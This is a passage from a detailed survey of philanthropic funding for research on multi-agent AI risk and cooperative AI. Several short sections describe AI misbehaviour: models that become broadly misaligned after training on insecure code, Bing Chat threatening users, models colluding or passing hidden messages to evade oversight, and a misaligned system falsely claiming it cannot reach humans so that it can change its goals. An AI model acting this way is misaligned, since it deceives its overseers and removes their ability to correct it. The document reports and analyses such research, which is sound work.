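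All three men have since done work that matters to the center. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed the framework behind safe Pareto improvements, and DiGiovanni now leads the center's research on them. Treutlein works at Truthful AI, a research group that has written several papers with the center's staff. Even a small grant can support someone who stays with a subject. In 2023 the fund paid $15,277 to release Nathaniel Sauerberg from teaching so he could study safe Pareto improvements. He was still presenting work on them in March 2026, at the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026).

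However, these are the easiest successes to find, and the managers chose people who already looked likely to do well. Oesterheld was in the fourth year of his doctorate and would probably have finished it without the fund. A fairer test would follow up the recipients of all 17 study and career grants, including the anonymous ones, and compare them with rejected applicants.

### A fund that has almost stopped

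The fund's new grants totaled about $531,000 in 2021, $199,000 in 2022, $100,000 in 2023 and $173,000 in 2024. Its only grant in 2025 was $1,300 to Anders Cairns Woodruff for research on why models become broadly misaligned. In early 2026 it gave $5,000 to Matt Hampton to model the conditions for specific harmful scenarios and £1,200 to Tim Parker for work on acausal interactions. Woodruff and Hampton were both fellows at the center in 2025. None of these three grants is for research on conflict or bargaining in the ordinary sense.

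The fund's page, the center's 2025 annual review and its summer 2026 update give no reason for the decline. The fund still accepts applications at any time, and the same three managers have made every decision since the start of 2023, so turnover among them is not the cause. The Effective Altruism Foundation, the Swiss charity that had paid out many of the grants, stopped operating in 2025, but the center was already paying most grants itself by then. The center may have had less staff time for the fund, since it says that departures in 2024 and 2025 made it cut back its community building. Donors may also have stopped giving.

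A shortage of money would be a reversal from 2019, when the fund seems to have had more money than suitable projects, much as the Cooperative AI Foundation did in 2024. In 2019 the managers gave $39,200 to the Wild Animal Initiative, partly because of "the currently large amount of funding available", although they did not believe that its research contributed to the fund's main priorities.

The fund has also become less open about its reasons. It published explanations for all 20 grants that began by 2021 but for none of the 26 since. On an older version of its grants page, the Center on Long-Term Risk promised explanations for the eight grants of 2022, but it has not published them. That version also gave a total of eight grants worth $132,500 for 2023, while the current list has five payments in that year, worth about $100,000, possibly because some awards were paid a few months later.

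The center now supports outside researchers mainly through its own programmes. Its summer fellowship had ten participants in 2024, four in 2025 and eight in 2026. In June 2026 it added a scheme for research affiliates, who work independently on topics such as new research agendas and the automation of conceptual research. These programmes give people support, supervision and colleagues. But the center's staff choose who takes part, so the programmes are a poor substitute for a fund that could back people the center disagrees with.

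### A director who came to doubt the mission

The center's own research has changed almost as much as its grantmaking. Jesse Clifton's 2020 agenda focused on conflict and cooperation among powerful AI systems, and covered bargaining, multi-agent reinforcement learning and acausal reasoning. The fund's managers cited it when explaining several early grants. In January 2025, Clifton stepped down as executive director because he was no longer confident that work of this kind reduces suffering.

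In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025), Clifton explains that he had become increasingly convinced that "we are clueless about the sign" of attempts to reduce s-risks, meaning that nobody can say whether they reduce or increase expected total suffering. Suppose a project makes a catastrophic war between AI systems less likely by one in a million, but may also make some other catastrophe more likely by anything from zero to two in a million. The net effect could then be anything from a benefit of one in a million to an equally large harm. Without a good reason to pick the midpoint over any other figure in that range, a donor can't conclude that the project is neutral, and doesn't know whether it helps.

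The other members of the center's conceptual research team, including DiGiovanni, had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. Clifton moved part-time to Polaris Ventures, now Macroscopic Ventures, to lead its grantmaking on animal welfare, though he was not confident that this work avoided the problem either. He thought it plausible that people are as clueless about how to improve total welfare in general as they are about how to reduce s-risks, which would weaken the case for much philanthropy aimed at the distant future.

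Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor interim research director. They wrote that they took these arguments seriously and accepted that it is hard to show that work on very unlikely outcomes does more good than harm, but they remained convinced that the center should continue. Taylor left in August 2025 and is now a trustee, as is Clifton. Cook still runs the center.

The center's 2025 programme included a direct response to such doubts, which it calls strategic readiness: working out when an attempt to reduce s-risks is safe enough to make. For example, an AI system that stands firm against threats may deter them, but two such systems may end up at war. A more yielding system avoids the war but invites others to exploit it. Before the center asks a company to change how its systems bargain, it would like to know which effect is larger and what could change the answer. Most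 of this research is not public, so outsiders can't judge how far it answers Clifton's objection.

### Why a conflict research group studies personas

Most of the Center on Long-Term Risk's empirical research now concerns personas, which the center defines loosely as collections of correlated tendencies in a language model. A person who is cruel to waiters is probably also unpleasant to colleagues, and a model that has learned from human writing may link such traits too. The center's *Model Persona Research Agenda* gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which briefly threatened users, argued with them about the date and expressed jealousy of one user's wife.

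Experiments listed in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* suggest that such links matter in training. In work to which the center contributed, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models' answers on unrelated subjects then included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. One explanation is that the models learned what kind of character would write such code, as well as how to write it.

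Personas matter to conflict because spite is one reason even clever agents might fail to settle. Suppose two AI systems can divide ten units of some resource, or fight and end up with two each. If each cares only about its own share, both prefer an even split, which gives each five, to a fight. But suppose each is spiteful and scores an outcome as its own share minus 1.5 times the other's. An even split is then worth 5 − 7.5 = −2.5 to each, while a fight is worth 2 − 3 = −1, so both prefer to fight. However they divide the ten units, their scores add up to −5, compared with −2 for a fight, so at least one of them would rather fight.

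The example shows the limits of safe Pareto improvements, which work by removing destruction that both sides want to avoid. A simulated war would not appeal to these two agents, because each wants the other to suffer real losses.

In one line of experiments on possible sources of spite, the center tested whether models become spiteful when they are trained on games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. A model trained only on such games may learn to aim for its opponent's loss, and may keep doing so in a game that both could win. The center had not published the results when it described the work in December 2025.

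When the center turned to personas, it also moved away from multi-agent research. Its earlier experiments measured traits that might cause suffering through conflict. It now aims to understand and steer how such traits arise, and it also studies sadism and other motives that could lead a single powerful system to cause suffering without any opponent. The center explains that it cannot study the future systems it worries about and that no particular path to catastrophe seems especially likely, so it wants research that would be useful in many scenarios. That is sensible if its aim is to reduce s-risks, but a donor who gives to the center for work on interactions between AI systems will now pay partly for research on the character of individual models.

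The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) announces that the center is narrowing its research further, to malevolent personas. Much of the work it published in the first half of the year was about the more general problem of teaching a model one trait from a set of examples without also teaching it another. Solving that problem has obvious uses for AI companies, which are also studying it, so the narrower focus probably moves the center toward work that fewer others are doing.

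### Making room for safe Pareto improvements

The center's remaining work on conflict is mostly about safe Pareto improvements, which aim to keep each side's bargaining position unchanged while making a breakdown less destructive, as when two armies accept the result of a simulated battle. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) gives the example of a commitment race in which two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource before either can check what the other has done.

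Another way to limit the damage is to give an AI system a surrogate goal. Suppose a system cares about people, so an enemy could threaten to hurt them. Its designers could make its successor care slightly more about something harmless, such as whether anybody destroys a certain worthless plastic disc. The enemy would then do better to threaten the disc, and if it carried out the threat, nobody would suffer. The successor has to give in to threats against the disc as often as the original system would have given in to threats against people, because otherwise the enemy would have no reason to change its target.

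DiGiovanni accepts that very advanced systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements on their own, but he worries that people or early AI systems might rule them out by mistake. For instance, developers might forbid a system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests allowing surrogate goals when no human can be reached, and thinks this exception would add very little risk. Safety teams may disagree, since a badly aligned system would have a reason to claim that it could not reach anyone, or that its new goal was only a surrogate.

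A more general difficulty is that an AI system may demand more if it expects a simulated war instead of a real one, much as drivers with full insurance may take less care. Suppose it demands 60% whether or not its counterpart accepts a safe Pareto improvement, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the counterpart would refuse. The prospect of a harmless war has raised its demand, and if the counterpart then refuses, the two may fight a real war over the higher demand. Researchers have not agreed whether a system should be allowed to bargain like this, and until they do, it is hard to tell an AI company exactly what to build.

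The center seems to have reached the same conclusion. In December 2025 it planned to turn its ideas into concrete, practical requests to AI companies. At a workshop in February 2026, outside experts stressed that it first needed clearer concepts and tests for unambiguous mistakes by current models. The April agenda puts more weight on both. It still includes a modest case for companies to keep the option open where this takes little effort. The center is also preparing to hand some of the theoretical work to AI research assistants, though DiGiovanni finds current models mostly poor at it.

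### The appeal for 2026

On 4 December 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk asked donors for $400,000 to meet its target budget for 2026. It wanted to hire one to three empirical researchers, a researcher for strategic readiness and a community coordinator, to pay for computing, and to keep enough in reserve to cover twelve months of spending. A funding shortfall had made its 2023 budget much smaller than its 2022 budget, according to its *Transparency* page.

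The center has not announced how much the appeal raised. Vili Kohonen joined the empirical team in June 2026, and the staff list now includes a research community manager, a role much like the coordinator position in the appeal. These appointments suggest that the center raised at least some of the money, though it could have paid for them from its reserves.

The center has more people working on personas than on safe Pareto improvements. It lists four empirical researchers and two conceptual ones, and six of its eight summer fellows in 2026 worked on personas, while one worked on safe Pareto improvements. The center says in its summer update that "very limited capacity" is holding back its work on safe Pareto improvements, so it ran a four-week online course in August, partly to find people it could hire. Strategic readiness is no longer a main research stream, although one fellow and several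 affiliates work on related questions.

The center has not yet published an annual review for 2026. DiGiovanni has set out plans for work on safe Pareto improvements in 2027, but warns that experts' feedback may change them.

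## What the large philanthropic funders have supported

The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Center on Long-Term Risk both rely on bigger donors, who spend most of their money on other causes. Macroscopic Ventures and the Foresight Institute name cooperation or conflict among AI systems as a priority in its own right. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund support this work less directly, by funding research on how a developer can oversee its own models or by giving general support to an organisation.

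### Macroscopic Ventures and a $3 million laboratory

According to the EA Forum, Macroscopic Ventures promised $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University in September 2021, four months after it committed the founding $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation. The money was for Vincent Conitzer's new Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab. The foundation also granted the lab $500,000, which its *Announcements* page describes as its first major grant. That money also came from Macroscopic, so one donor effectively supplied all $3.5 million.

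The foundation's grant list leaves out most of the $3 million, so it gives an incomplete picture of this donor's interests. The $3 million is about four-fifths of the total for the foundation's 17 published grants. Including it also makes the later shift away from theory look much larger, with theory's share of funding falling from 78% for projects that began by 2023 to 11% for those that began in 2024 or 2025.

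Macroscopic's priorities have also changed. At the end of 2023, the Forum's entry listed academic fields that Macroscopic funded, such as decision theory, game theory, population ethics, and peace and conflict studies. By April 2026, it listed problems instead: existential risks from conflict, catastrophic misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and the welfare of AI systems. It now mentions cooperative AI as one way to reduce the risks from conflict. Forum users write these entries, so part of the change may be in how they describe the funder.

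The other past grants listed on the EA Forum, to the Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program at New York University and to the Institute for Law and AI, fit the wider list. According to its Idealist profile, Macroscopic also covers animal welfare, and its team of 14 expects to deploy much more money in the coming years. Multi-agent research therefore competes with more causes for Macroscopic's money than it did in 2021, but the budget is probably growing.

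### Twenty-one research areas at Coefficient Giving

In early 2025, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for technical AI safety research. It expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months (*Request for Proposals*, 2025), more than ten times the total of the Cooperative AI Foundation's published grants. The request described 21 research areas and marked eight as favourites.

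None of the 21 summaries concerns agents with different principals, but two of the favourites concern what models might do together. Control evaluations test whether badly aligned models could collude to escape human oversight. In encoded reasoning, models put hidden meanings into text that looks ordinary, including messages to other models.

This work is easily confused with research that merely uses several models. In a debate, for example, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The purpose is to help the judge supervise models that may know more than the judge does, so the second debater is a tool for overseeing the first. Or suppose a company has one model write software and another check it. A checker that misses a flaw because it reads code poorly has failed at its own job, but if it recognises a signal from the writer and lets the flaw through, the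 harm comes from the interaction. Research on the second problem is multi-agent safety work, and Open Philanthropy was eager to fund it, but both models belong to one company, which has the authority to retrain or replace either of them.

Open Philanthropy gave no explicit reason for leaving out agents with different principals, but its motives for the call help explain the omission. It described two scenarios, one with systems at about human level and one with superintelligence. In both, it was mainly worried that an AI system might develop goals that conflict with those of its developers and users. It warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their projects to these scenarios. A researcher who wanted to study Ana's and Ben's restaurant assistants would have had trouble making that connection, because both assistants do exactly what their users want.

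Another reason for the omission is the grant evaluators' own expertise. Open Philanthropy wrote that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and was not a list of the most important directions. The omission is therefore weak evidence that the funder had examined multi-agent risk and found it unimportant. The bias could also sustain itself, since evaluators who fund what they know will mostly learn more about the same subjects.

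Open Philanthropy required projects to study language models or produce insights that could plausibly transfer to them. This would have made it harder to fund research on the kind of small learning agents found in many of the Cooperative AI Foundation's early grants. Open Philanthropy also set a high bar for conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, which would have included much of the Center on Long-Term Risk's thinking about bargaining.

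Open Philanthropy listed other funders for applicants whose projects did not fit. In June 2025, the list included Schmidt Sciences, the UK AI Security Institute and the Foresight Institute, but not the Cooperative AI Foundation. The omission may mean very little, because Open Philanthropy invited any AI safety grantmaker to write in and join the list. Still, a researcher with a multi-agent project would not have learned from the list about the one foundation devoted to the subject.

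The call does not cover everything Coefficient Giving supports, and a search for grants labelled "multi-agent" could also miss relevant money, such as Good Ventures' support for Sourbut. Coefficient Giving is also changing how it finds projects. It closed its separate call on AI governance in January 2026 and moved staff time towards looking for gaps itself. This could help a neglected subject if staff think to look there.

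### Who recommended what at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $200,000 in general support for the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) states that a few recommendations may fall through for practical reasons, so it confirms the decision but not the payment. The amount looks modest compared with the fund's earlier support for the center.

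Twelve evaluators, called recommenders, took part in the 2025 round: six in a main track, three in a fairness track and three in a freedom track. Each recommender estimated how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant. Jaan Tallinn, who provides the money, decided how much to rely on each recommender and could adjust the results at the end. The fund also created a "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated evaluator that uses the average of everyone's estimates.

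The freedom track recommended $83,000 of the center's $200,000 and the simulated evaluator recommended the other $117,000, with nothing from the main track. The simulated evaluator uses average scores, so it can favour an applicant that most recommenders did not fund. Suppose that two recommenders can fund one applicant each. The first scores applicant A at 10, B at 1 and C at 8, while the second scores A at 1, B at 10 and C at 8. The recommenders fund A and B, but the simulated evaluator funds C, because C averages 8 while A and B each average 5.5. The center may have been a second choice of this kind for several recommenders, though one or two very high scores could also have raised its average.

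Two other recipients could count as doing multi-agent work. The fund recommended $706,000 for the Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group, which studies systems made up of many people and AIs, and $66,000 for Modeling Cooperation. It described both grants only as general support. If Modeling Cooperation's Foresight grant is typical, the group's name is misleading, because that grant paid for a web application used in workshops where officials and executives act out possible futures of AI.

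The three organisations received recommendations totalling $972,000, of which $838,000 came from the freedom track's three recommenders. That was 6% of all the money those three recommended. The main track's six recommenders recommended slightly more money overall, but only $17,000 of it, or 0.1%, was for these organisations. The fund's support for this area therefore depended on very few people, who may have cared more about concentrated power than about multi-agent risk. The recommenders change from round to round, so an organisation that did well in 2025 has little reason to expect the same result.

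The fund also made $332,000 of the $972,000 a matching pledge, which it pays only as the recipients raise money from other donors.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, including $6 million to $12 million for three new themes: climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. That leaves $14 million to $28 million for the three tracks that existed in 2025, when the fund recommended $34.33 million. The lower figure is poor evidence of a cut, because the 2025 total far exceeded the $10 million to $20 million the fund had estimated before that round. The fund planned to announce its main recommendations in September 2026 and those for the new themes by the end of November.

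### The Foresight Institute's multi-agent call

The Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit founded in 1986, has gone furthest in devoting a funding call to the subject. Its *Request for Proposals* on "multi-agent security" argues that AI systems will increasingly operate among other AIs and people whose goals often conflict. Their interactions may lead to deception, collusion or concentrated power, but could also enable new kinds of cooperation. Like Hammond and colleagues, Foresight concludes that designing good individual agents is not enough.

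It invited projects on detecting and preventing collusion and manipulation, on agents that can negotiate and enforce deals that leave somebody better off and nobody worse off, and on AI tools that help groups of people form shared preferences and make decisions. The Cooperative AI Foundation has also funded all three kinds of project.

Foresight and the Cooperative AI Foundation prefer different styles of work. Foresight favours prototypes that people can test in realistic settings over pure theory, and it promotes open-source methods. It is also more relaxed about improving what agents can do than the Cooperative AI Foundation, which aims for differential progress. One of Foresight's past projects built game environments for research on both safety and capabilities.

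Other past projects include a method for detecting collusion in large populations of learning agents from limited observations of their behavior, and support for doctoral research on multi-agent safety at Oxford. Foresight lists eight grantees, including Chandler Smith of the Cooperative AI Foundation, so even this funder's grants are not wholly separate from the network around Macroscopic.

Some of the projects funded under the call don't fit its label. The Foresight Institute described seven projects on an earlier version of the page. Four are about risks or conflicts among several AI systems, such as tests of whether agents can collude through hidden messages while a hostile overseer watches. A fifth aims to make agents better at cooperating without disempowering others. The other two have little to do with interactions among AI systems, although both may be worth funding. One is Modeling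 Cooperation's web application. The other is a study of embedded agency, the problem of how an agent should reason when its own machinery is part of the world it acts on, which an agent would face even if it were alone in the world.

Foresight awards $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year across all its programmes, and its grants in this area typically ranged from $10,000 to over $300,000. Eight grants of that size could have totalled anywhere from $80,000 to $2.4 million, so the size of the programme is hard to estimate from the grantee list alone.

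The subject is now part of a larger call, Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, under the name "supercollaboration and decentralized alignment". The deadline is 31 October 2026. Foresight still wants both better cooperation and protection against collusion, and it says that the structures that let agents cooperate are the natural place to build safeguards. It now also emphasizes keeping AI systems safe without a central authority, for instance by having agents monitor one another. Foresight argues that putting all oversight in one institution or one model would create a danger of its own.

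One idea it hopes to fund comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who proposes that agents with different preferences agree on boundaries they will all respect. This is an alternative to combining their preferences, as Procaccia is trying to do. Two neighbours with a fence can live in peace without either knowing what the other wants to grow. A fence also works as a Schelling point, a solution people settle on without discussion because it stands out.

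This approach is attractive, but it works best where it is already clear what belongs to whom. The free tables in a restaurant belong to neither Ana nor Ben, so two assistants that respect each other's boundaries could still book them all. Somebody would first have to decide how many tables a diner may reserve, which brings back the conflict over preferences. A project that dealt with such cases would be more useful than another demonstration that agents can respect an obvious boundary.

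Foresight's new grants are smaller, typically $30,000 to $100,000, though it plans to make larger grants in this area than in human empowerment or AI insurance. It strongly prefers applicants who will work in person at one of its research hubs, and it looks for meaningful results within one to three years because it expects very capable AI soon. These conditions suit a small team with a working prototype much better than a university laboratory that wants to train doctoral students.

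### Public outreach at the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, lists eight grants to institutions on its *2025 Grants* page. None of the descriptions mentions interactions among AI systems. The grants include support for online videos about AI by the production company HITRECORD, a faith-based initiative in Utah, a project on AI and the family, and a fellowship for people who want careers in European AI policy.

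The eight grants mostly aim to inform the public, shape policy and train people for policy work, according to their stated purposes. This could still reduce multi-agent risks if it led to better rules. The institute chose to highlight these eight and awarded many of its other 2025 grants through separate calls for proposals, so they can't be used to calculate percentages for all its grants.

One of the eight went to Foresight, but for a programme on hopeful visions of the future. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommended $175,000 in general support for Foresight in 2025. Some of that money may have funded multi-agent grants, which creates another risk of double counting.

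### How large a share?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round shows most clearly how much the answer depends on the counting rule, because the fund published an amount for nearly every recipient. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the AI part of the round at about $29 million. Each row below includes everything in the row above it.

| What counts | Amount | Share of AI grants |
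|---|---|---|
| The third of the Center on Long-Term Risk's researchers who work mainly on conflict and bargaining | $67,000 | 0.2% |
| The whole grant to the center | $200,000 | 0.7% |
| The Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group and Modeling Cooperation | $972,000 | 3.4% |
| PIBBSS, MATS and Foresight, which train or fund some multi-agent researchers | $2,450,000 | 8.4% |

The largest figure is more than thirty times the smallest. The first row is probably closest to what a donor means by paying for multi-agent research, but it depends on the assumption that the center divides general support evenly among its researchers. The last row is certainly too high, since most people who train at PIBBSS and MATS work on other subjects.

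Even the last row leaves out the $548,000 that the fund recommended for METR. The grant would not have counted as multi-agent funding in 2025, but in 2026 METR helped to investigate how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and it produced some of the best evidence on multi-agent safety.

The same approach gives a rough comparison of three funders. The narrow rule includes funding for work mainly about interactions among AI systems with different principals or different goals, and all funding for the Cooperative AI Foundation and Conitzer's lab. The broad rule adds work on collusion among one developer's models and everything in the last row of the table above.

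| Funder | Base for the percentage | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macroscopic Ventures | About $30 million in grants in 2025, for all causes | About 12% | At least 12% |
| Coefficient Giving | 21 areas in the 2025 technical call | 0% | 10% (2 areas) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $29 million in AI grants in 2025 | 0.2% | 8.4% |

The figure for Macroscopic is an estimate from its commitments. The foundation's accounts describe a commitment of $11.4 million over four years, or $2.85 million a year. If Macroscopic spread its $3 million for Conitzer's lab over five years, the length of the foundation's own grant to the lab, that adds $0.6 million a year. The total of $3.45 million is about 12% of the $30 million Macroscopic gave in 2025. The share of its AI safety grants alone would be higher, because the $30 million also covers causes such as AI welfare. Including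 grants to the Center on Long-Term Risk would raise it further. But some of the foundation's money went to projects about human cooperation, and a good deal of it was still unspent at the end of 2024.

The percentages for Coefficient Giving describe the work it invited, not the work it funded. It was willing to fund some projects outside its 21 areas, so the true figure under the narrow rule may be above zero. If it had spread the $40 million evenly across the 21 areas, the two on collusion and hidden messages would together have received $3.8 million, but they were among its favourites, so they may well have received more.

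On these assumptions, the three funders together put about $3.5 million of $99 million (4%) into multi-agent work under the narrow rule, and $9.7 million (10%) under the broad rule. The percentages could easily be wrong by half, and they leave out three other funders. The Future of Life Institute and Foresight do not give enough detail for the same calculation. The Long-Term Future Fund mostly makes small grants to individuals, so including it would probably change the total very little.

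Macroscopic supplied about 98% of the money under the narrow rule, and without it the share falls from 4% to 0.1%. Under the broad rule, removing Macroscopic only lowers the share from 10% to 9%. The other two funders supported research on whether a developer's models might collude against it, as well as organisations that do some multi-agent work among other things. Research on agents that faithfully serve different people depended almost entirely on Macroscopic.

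## The joint funding call of 2026

On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind announced a funding call worth up to $10 million, together with Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org. The partners want research on how to keep the world safe when different people and companies deploy millions of interacting agents. Macroscopic Ventures had paid for nearly all the earlier work on agents with different principals, so the call could make the field much less dependent on one donor.

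It is unclear how much less, because none of the partners has published its contribution. If the foundation is contributing, some of that money probably comes from Macroscopic too. Other joint funds are more open about who contributes what. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million, or about a fifth, of the roughly £27 million in the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

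Applicants to the joint call could ask for up to $300,000 for exploratory work, or for $300,000 to $1 million for more ambitious or collaborative projects. Projects last one to two years. The full $10 million would pay for ten awards of $1 million or 33 of $300,000.

In 2024 the foundation committed about £660,000 ($860,000) to three grants. The joint call is nearly twelve times as large, and its biggest awards could be double the foundation's biggest published grant. But the foundation received too few strong proposals in 2024. Larger awards make it easier to spend more, and Google and Schmidt Sciences can probably reach researchers who have never heard of the foundation. However, applicants had only eight weeks, a short time to organise a project across several universities.

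The partners promised decisions in autumn 2026 and have not announced any winners. The page with the research agenda of the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners listed none in early September. Winners of two-year awards may not be guaranteed the full amount, since Schmidt Sciences usually funds one year at a time and decides on the next after reviewing progress.

### Four research areas

The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners put "sandboxes and testbeds" first because they think a lack of realistic simulations is holding back other research. They want simulations in which large populations of agents, built on the most advanced models, interact for long periods with realistic tools, memories and budgets. One project they suggest would test whether small, cheap models can stand in for the advanced ones. Suppose an advanced agent costs $2 an hour to run and a cheap imitation costs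 5 cents. A market of 1,000 agents that runs for 100 hours would cost $200,000 with the advanced agents, most of a smaller award, and $5,000 with the imitations. The imitations would be no use if they colluded less than the advanced agents, so researchers would first have to run both in small markets and compare them.

The second area is the science of agent networks, which concerns how a group's behaviour depends on its members and their connections. A project could look for the point at which an attack starts to spread. If each compromised agent compromises 0.9 others on average, one successful attack will affect about ten agents in total before dying out. If the average is 1.1, the attack can keep growing until it runs short of targets. Giving each agent a few more contacts might therefore turn a local failure into a widespread one. The partners are particularly interested in sudden changes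 like this, which they call "phase transitions".

The third area covers the infrastructure that agents use to identify themselves, build reputations and make commitments. Reputation works among people partly because nobody can easily become someone else. But the owner of an agent that has cheated can delete it and launch a copy under a new name. A project could attack existing reputation systems this way and then test remedies, such as making new identities expensive. The partners say they would reject a proposal that applied a human reputation system to agents without dealing with such problems.

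In the fourth area, oversight and control, the partners want ways to detect collusion, trace failures to their source and intervene. A typical difficulty is that each company sees only its own agents' messages. A project could try to detect a cartel from the prices and timing of agents' offers, without reading private messages, and measure how often the method wrongly flags honest sellers.

The partners expect work in the later areas to build on work in the earlier ones. But the projects will presumably all start at about the same time, so a team that studies oversight may not get the testbed it needs until its grant is nearly over. Applicants can propose collaborations and request particular testbeds, but this will only help if the partners consider how the projects depend on each other when they choose teams.

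The call also excludes much of what the field used to do. Classic games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma are out of scope unless the applicant has a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents. Purely conceptual work is also out of scope unless it has a plausible route to technical use. Work on small learning agents and theories of bargaining would struggle to qualify, as it would under Coefficient Giving's 2025 call. Researchers who do such work have few other sources of funding, since the foundation has listed no deadline for its own research grants since January 2025.

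### The test of philanthropic fit

The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners list eight selection criteria but do not say how much weight each has. Most are standard for research funding, such as scientific quality, the team's expertise and cost. The unusual one is "philanthropic fit", which requires that companies be unlikely to solve the problem themselves.

To pass this test, an applicant has to explain who would benefit from the research and why none of them will pay for it. A filter that stops fraud on one online marketplace would probably fail the test, because the marketplace has good reason to buy it. A study of how fraud moves between five rival marketplaces has a better chance, since each marketplace would get only part of the benefit and would have to share data with its competitors.

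Companies might also fund the applicant's work jointly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has awarded more than $5 million to 11 grantees through its AI Safety Fund. According to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, one of them is working on oversight of multi-agent networks.

Reviewers will often struggle to apply the test because they don't know what companies are planning. If Google DeepMind knows that Google is about to build something, it can save the partners from paying for the same thing. But it could also benefit from calling a problem unprofitable when Google would prefer someone else to pay.

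### General intelligence from a network of agents

The partners say that three papers inspired the call: the 2025 report on multi-agent risks, a paper from Google DeepMind and a programme thesis from ARIA.

The first, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that can do together what none of them can do alone. Most safety researchers imagine a single system instead. In the paper's example, one agent has to produce a financial report. It asks a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to write code that analyses the trends, and then it writes the summary itself. Companies have a reason to build such networks because a cheap specialised agent is often good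 enough.

If AGI arrived this way, developers might have no single system to test, and people might not notice when it happened. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems that no member could solve alone, and for clusters that stay together and exchange a lot of information.

The argument depends on networks becoming much more capable than the best single model. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, they noted that most models failed at software tasks that would take a person more than about three hours. By May 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. The more one model can do alone, the less a network adds. Companies might still use networks to save money, but the dangerous abilities would then already exist in a single model, where its developer could test for them. The paper's proposals would still be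 useful, since several very capable systems could also interact badly.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade in a controlled market. The idea builds on the paper *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which classifies agent economies by whether somebody designed them and by how freely they connect with the human economy. The market's rules would be the first of four layers of defence. The others are minimum safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside regulation such as liability and insurance.

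One rule would make agents deposit a bond before they take on risky tasks. An agent would lose its bond if an independent overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. If an agent can gain $100 by cheating, is caught one time in five, and keeps the $100 even when caught, the bond has to be more than $500 to make cheating unprofitable. A bond that large could keep out small, honest businesses, so better detection would be valuable because it would allow a smaller bond.

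Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that several layers of defence are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. If each of four layers misses one harmful action in ten, and the misses are independent, only one in 10,000 gets through. But if the same trick works against all four, one in ten gets through. This could well happen if the agents, the monitors and the AI judges all rely on similar models.

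The market also needs somebody to run it. A company or group of agents that gained control of the central infrastructure could switch off the safeguards or turn them against others. Tomašev and colleagues recognize this danger but leave solving it to future work.

### Contracts between agents

Alex Obadia and Nicola Greco are more optimistic in the programme thesis, ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026). They argue that if agents can find someone to deal with, negotiate terms and enforce the agreement with very little effort or expense, people will be able to make deals that are too much trouble today.

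For example, a delivery van's agent could pay residents a small pollution fee to use their street. Suppose a shortcut is worth 50p to the driver and the fumes cost each household 2p. If there are 20 households, the driver pays 40p and takes the shortcut, and nobody is worse off. If there are 30, the fee is 60p and the van takes the longer route. A ban on vans would prevent the worthwhile trip past 20 households, while with no rule the driver would also take the shortcut past 30, where the fumes cost residents more than the driver gains.

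Other contracts would become possible for the first time. For example, a borrower might want a lender to check her bank records and then forget them. A human loan officer can promise to do this but can't prove that he has. With AI agents, the borrower's agent would first find out what she is willing to reveal. It would then agree terms with the lender's agent, and the two would choose cryptography or secure hardware that can enforce those terms. Finally, her agent would give her evidence that the records are gone.

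ARIA believes it can work on coordination separately from alignment, and make progress even with "'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents". This is plausible up to a point, since good security does not depend on everyone being honest. But a secure contract only makes the parties do what they agreed, and two sellers' agents could use one to enforce a price-fixing deal. ARIA itself warns that agents that understand cryptography might form cartels against humans. It also lists hidden communication as an advantage agents have over people, while the partners in the joint call are asking for tools to detect it. ARIA could end up funding work that improves agents' hidden communication in one programme and work to detect it in the other.

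ARIA has budgeted £49.8 million (about $65 million) for Scaling Trust, six and a half times the size of the joint call. Even over five years, that would be $13 million a year, nearly four times the narrow estimate of what Macroscopic, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together gave to multi-agent work in 2025. But much of the money is for making agents better at secure deals, so it would not all count as safety research. In February 2026, ARIA dropped game theory as one of the programme's main research subjects and added the study of agents that design their own security protocols. The programme will therefore probably do more to stop agents from cheating one another than to resolve conflicts between the people they serve.

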